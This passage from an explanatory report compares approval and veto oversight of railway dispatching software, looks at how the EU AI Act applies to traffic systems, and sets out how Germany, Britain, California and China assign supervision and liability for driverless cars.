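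| Condition | Dispatching, six minutes | Braking, two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough, unless many conflicts arise together | Too little to notice the failure and act |
| Information | Staff may know about events missing from the data | The failure is visible only when the car should already be braking |
| Authority | The dispatcher can reject the plan | A person at the wheel can brake; a remote assistant normally can't |
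| Skill | Fades unless dispatchers still order trains themselves | Braking is easy, but staying alert is not |
| Alternative | The existing plan or another order | An earlier stop, which is no longer possible |

Drivers who aren't watching the road need even longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. People can influence braking decisions only beforehand, by deciding where the car may drive, how fast it may go near a school and when to suspend the service.

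Of the conditions for effective supervision, a workable alternative to the software is the one a railway can most easily lose without noticing. Suppose a dispatcher can direct 25 trains by hand, and the railway uses software to let each dispatcher supervise 80. The dispatcher can still reject a single plan, but switching the software off would leave 55 trains without a dispatcher. The authority to switch it off is therefore little use unless the railway keeps enough trained staff on call or can quickly reduce traffic.

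### Approval or veto

If the last time to decide passes without an answer, the old plan stays in force under approval, while the software's plan takes effect under a veto, as in the Austrian countdown. Which is better therefore depends on the recommendations that nobody gets round to checking. Suppose a good recommendation saves *S* minutes of delay, a bad one costs *L*, and a share *q* of them are bad. Letting the software act is better on average if

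$$(1-q)S > qL \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad q < \frac{S}{S+L}$$

If a good recommendation saves five minutes and a bad one wastes 20, a veto is better as long as fewer than one in five recommendations are bad. If a bad one wastes 95 minutes, for instance by sending a train into a closed station, the limit is one in 20.

This favours a veto for small, frequent changes in ordinary traffic, provided that the interlocking still guards against collisions. It favours approval for changes that are hard to reverse, and whenever sensors or closure data are unreliable, which raises *q*. A railway could switch between the two, but it would need to detect bad data before the software acts on them. In its approval mode, an Italian prototype shown by Europe's Rail asks an operator to approve each solution but acts automatically in emergencies. This saves time when little is available, but it also removes human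 approval when the situation is likely to be unusual.

The arithmetic leaves out how each arrangement changes people's behaviour. Having to approve every recommendation keeps a dispatcher involved but encourages hasty clicking. If plans go ahead unless the dispatcher vetoes them, the record doesn't show whether a dispatcher who did nothing had studied the plan and agreed or was on the telephone. A railway that sets a countdown for vetoes could log whether anyone opened the details before it expired, and sometimes insert a harmless test plan that a careful dispatcher would stop.

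## Who must oversee and who is liable under the law

The law seldom requires a person to approve transport software's decisions. More often, it requires a company to show that its system is safe and to have someone available who can intervene. When people get hurt, a company or its insurer usually pays, but the person supervising may still be prosecuted.

### Traffic lights under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Their makers must manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. One entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic, but it does not mention railways.

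The Digital Omnibus, adopted as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), redefined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. An explanatory passage adds that software meant only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient has no safety purpose. A traffic-light system would be a safety component if its failure endangered people, even if its maker argued that it only shortens queues.

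In draft examples, the European Commission classifies AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights itself as high-risk, but not a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly changing anything. By that test, a system like Seattle's SCOOT would be high-risk if it counts as AI, whereas Google's Project Green Light probably would not be, because engineers enter its suggestions by hand.

The draft's warning of head-on collisions if two streams of traffic cross is debatable, because the fixed-rule device in a traffic-light controller already prevents conflicting green lights. Its other concerns, such as blocked ambulances and chain-reaction crashes in congestion, are more convincing. The distinction also gives cities a reason to have an engineer approve each change, even if the engineer accepts every change without looking.

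Cities can't yet rely on these examples. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026, two months before the new definition became law. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines have no formal adoption timetable and will not be binding even once adopted. The OECD had already called for clear, practical guidance on the Act for the transport sector.

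The Omnibus also postponed the duties for listed uses such as road traffic management from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties will not apply to a system already in use by then unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Since public authorities run most traffic lights, many cities could use an existing system for more than three years before it must comply.

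### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it in a safe state. The maker must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

Oversight only has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a person need not approve each decision. Approval, veto and monitoring could all comply. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for some systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

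The weakest part of Article 14 is the provision on automation bias, because a supervisor can be aware of the bias and still miss errors. A maker might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual, but measuring how many errors supervisors catch would show whether supervision works. The requirement for a safe state also needs care. Adaptive traffic lights can return to fixed timings, but cars that all stop at once can block city streets, as San Francisco's power cut showed.

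### The separate route for trains and cars

Most of the AI Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly to high-risk AI in trains and road vehicles, because both already have their own safety legislation. The EU will instead add corresponding requirements to railway and vehicle law "in due course".

| System | Does Article 14 apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI that adjusts traffic lights itself | Yes, under the Commission's draft | 2 December 2027 |
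| AI that suggests timings to an engineer | Probably not | None |
| AI that advises a train dispatcher | Probably not | None |
| Learned obstacle detection on a train | Only through future railway rules | Not yet set |
| Driving software in a robotaxi | Only through future vehicle rules | Not yet set |

On 2 August 2028, the other date in the Omnibus, the high-risk rules begin to apply to AI in regulated products such as lifts. From then on, the Act will also classify some AI in trains and cars as high-risk, but the detailed duties will still have to come from railway and vehicle law.

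A system that retimes traffic lights may therefore face stricter AI rules than one that decides the order of trains. That makes some sense, because railways have stronger protection against collisions than roads do. But it also means the AI Act will do little to ensure that dispatchers can challenge their software, so railways have to ensure this themselves.

### Who authorises a change on the railway

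A railway company needs authorisation to put a new type of train into service. In the EU, the manufacturer or operator applies to the European Union Agency for Railways, or can choose the national safety authority if the train will run in only one country. National authorities also authorise trackside signalling. Before authorisation, an independent body checks the equipment against European technical specifications.

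When a company proposes a change to equipment or working methods that may affect safety, it first decides whether the change is significant. Under European rules, it must consider how serious a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, whether staff can monitor and reverse it, and what other recent changes it adds to. If the change is significant, the company must carry out a full risk assessment and have an independent body examine it.

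A railway that installs software only to advise dispatchers may reasonably conclude that the change is not significant, because staff can switch the software off and the interlocking still checks every route. If the railway later lets the software send its plans straight to the interlocking, it should reassess the change, because no person then checks for closures missing from the data. This arrangement is weak because the company proposing a change is the first to judge how much scrutiny the change needs.

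Network managers have a separate duty of fairness. EU law requires them to allocate track capacity without discrimination, and since 2016 it has expressly required traffic management to be transparent and non-discriminatory too. A train company that believes it is repeatedly disadvantaged can complain to the national regulator. The network manager can't answer the complaint by blaming its software, which is why DB InfraGO wanted a dispatching method it could justify to the regulator.

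### Four ways to regulate a car without a driver

Germany, Britain, California and China all allow cars without a driver on board, but they assign responsibility differently.

| Place | Person at a distance | Who compensates an injured person first | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A named person acts as technical supervision | The vehicle's keeper, through its insurer | In force since July 2021 |
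| Great Britain | The operator must detect and respond to problems | The insurer, which can then claim from whoever was at fault | Pilot permits available; most of the 2024 Act due in late 2027 |
| California | The company keeps a communication link to a remote operator | Usually the company, under ordinary negligence and product law | Permits in force; Waymo barred from freeways |
| China | Taxi firms may use remote safety staff | Under Shenzhen's rules, the vehicle's owner or manager | Ministry guidelines and city rules |

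#### Germany

Germany needed its own law because there were no harmonised international rules, according to the reasons given for the 2021 bill, published by the Bundestag. Driverless cars may operate only in approved areas. The law firm Luther's *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren* explains that these cars need no driver, but a person must act as technical supervisor and be able to intervene in an emergency.

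The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly. The car must alert the supervisor when it can't continue within its rules, and the supervisor can then approve a manoeuvre it proposes or switch it off. The job is therefore closer to Waymo's remote assistance than to a safety driver's work, though German law gives the supervisor personal duties.

Most duties fall on the keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle. *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* (Kleemann and Arzt, 2021) points out that someone who only wanted a car for private use could hardly fulfil them. As with ordinary cars, the keeper must compensate injured people even if nobody was negligent. A supervisor can also be liable for negligence, and a 2026 paper by the Bundestag's research service describes technical supervision as a new liable party.

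The keeper must fully check the vehicle every 90 days. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, calls this fixed interval disproportionate because the cars continuously diagnose themselves. It also calls a compulsory test drive before departure unnecessary. Self-diagnosis may justify longer intervals for parts it covers well, but it finds only faults that engineers designed it to detect. The driverless train in Yokohama, for example, reported no fault before it set off in the wrong direction with a broken cable.

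#### Great Britain

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* counts a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it so they can intervene immediately. A company therefore can't rely on an alert safety driver to make up for weak software. The government must also set safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

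That is a higher standard than the average driver meets, according to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

The government proposes to judge cars mainly by how they behave, for instance whether they anticipate hazards and obey traffic rules. Examiners can assess this before a company has driven the hundreds of millions of miles needed to compare deaths. But they can judge only the situations they test, and a later update can change how the car behaves, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed. The Act therefore requires a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", to ensure that the car continues to meet the test.

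The Act creates a "user-in-charge" for cars that sometimes need a person to take over. While the car drives itself, this person is generally not criminally liable for how it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A licensed operator must oversee each journey made by a car with nobody in charge on board. Anyone who uses such a car without that oversight or an authorised system could go to prison for up to two years, or for life if the car kills someone.

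Most of this is not yet in force. The part on passenger permits began to apply on 15 May 2026, and the government expects the rest to take effect in late 2027. In the meantime, the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets conditions for pilots without a safety driver. Companies need a safety case and insurance, must limit remote assistance to advice, and must send a first report within 24 hours of learning of certain incidents, such as collisions.

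If a driverless service resembles a taxi, each taxi licensing authority in its area must also consent before the government grants a permit, under the UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends giving Transport for London the power to license these services itself. The Assembly's transport committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's streets.

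#### The United States

The US government has traditionally let carmakers certify their own vehicles and ordered recalls when it has found defects. Under a standing order from NHTSA, companies must also report crashes of automated vehicles. Since June 2025, they have had five days to report the most serious ones, including those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or deploy an airbag. They must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. The order doesn't require companies to show beforehand that their cars are safe.

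California requires separate permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles for testing with a driver, testing without one and public use. A robotaxi company needs a further permit from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. The department used its powers to order Waymo off the freeways in November 2026. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a car without a driver breaks a traffic law.

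#### China

China has regulated driverless cars mainly through ministry guidelines and city rules. The Ministry of Transport's 2023 guidelines let fully driverless taxis operate in designated areas if the city government agrees and there is at least one remote safety worker for every three cars. At that ratio, Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 would have needed about 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. The ratio gives staff more time for each car, but it doesn't ensure that they will notice a fault within a second or two.

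Shenzhen's 2022 rules make the driver liable for a crash. If the car has no driver, its owner or manager is liable, but can recover the cost from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. Beijing's municipal rules took effect in April 2025. In December 2025, the national industry ministry approved two SAE Level 3 models, which still need a driver, for trials on specified roads.

### A dispatcher accepts bad advice

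Suppose engineers closed a line an hour ago, but nobody has entered the closure into the dispatching software. The software recommends diverting an express onto that line. The dispatcher accepts, the signaller agrees and the interlocking shows the route as clear.

In the harmless version, the signaller discovers the closure just in time and stops the train, which arrives 70 minutes late. In Germany, a passenger with an €80 single ticket can claim 25% of the fare, or €20, from the train company under EU law. In Britain, most train companies would refund the full price of a single ticket after such a delay. The dispatcher owes the passengers nothing in either country. After compensating passengers, the train company may recover money from the network manager, depending on their contract.

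Suppose the train hits an excavator that the track sensors did not detect, injuring several passengers. In Germany, railway companies must compensate injured passengers up to a legal limit without proof of negligence, unless force majeure caused the accident. The train company and the network manager can then settle the costs between themselves. DB InfraGO developed ADA-PMB itself, so if that software had given the advice, the company could not easily blame an outside supplier.

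If a supplier had sold the software, the passengers might also have a claim against the supplier. The EU's new product liability rules explicitly treat software as a product and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. They cover injuries caused by defects, but not the cost of a late train. The supplier could argue that its software worked correctly but the railway gave it the wrong data.

In Britain, the injured passengers would normally have to show that someone was negligent. They wouldn't have to sue the dispatcher or signaller personally, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the employer must also protect the public as far as is reasonably practicable and, if prosecuted, must prove that it did. Employees must also take reasonable care.

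In both countries, a company therefore pays most of the compensation, but prosecutors can still charge the people at the desk. After two trains collided at Bad Aibling in Bavaria in 2016, killing 12 people, a court sentenced the signaller to three and a half years in prison. He had been playing a game on his phone and had wrongly authorised a train to proceed. In the imagined accident, investigators would focus on whether the dispatcher or signaller knew of the closure. Someone who had read the closure notice and still approved the plan would be in a much worse legal position than someone who had never received it.

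The electronic record could mislead a court. An entry such as "accepted at 10:14" looks like a considered decision, even if the dispatcher had 19 other recommendations waiting. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts that after an accident it will matter how closely a supervisor followed the instructions. Railways should therefore also record how many recommendations were waiting, what information the dispatcher could see and how much time was left to decide.

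### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system and its maker by absorbing the blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018 is the usual example. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Yet the NTSB had also found serious faults in how Uber designed and ran its tests.

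The main reply is that the operator bore some of the blame, because she was watching television when her job was to watch the road. If supervisors could never be held responsible, they would have less reason to stay alert, and companies might find it easier to claim that nobody was to blame for what the software did.

That is a good reason to hold supervisors responsible for what they could reasonably have done, but not for the design of the system. Blame also affects what companies repair. Suppose a €2 million repair would prevent accidents costing €5 million. If the company bears the full €5 million, the repair is worth making. If it bears only 30%, because courts and insurers attribute the rest to the people supervising, the repair saves it only €1.5 million, so it has a financial reason to leave the fault in place.

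Britain's Act is meant to match responsibility to control, so it protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how the car drives. The protection ends if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in time. Drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took up to 25.7 seconds to resume control, so a ten-second limit would leave the slowest unprotected for more than 15 seconds before they were driving again. The Act requires the time limit to be long enough for the person to take over, and the car to deal safely with someone who doesn't respond. If the car doesn't, the person may keep the protection.

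But the person has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the time to take over had not run out. The evidence is likely to be in the car's data, which the manufacturer may control, so a fair trial may depend on whether the person can obtain that data.

Drivers in London's first robotaxi service don't have this protection. Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the companies used the ordinary private-hire route, under which the driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible even while the software drives. At that time, no company in London had completed even the first stage of the process for a driverless permit.
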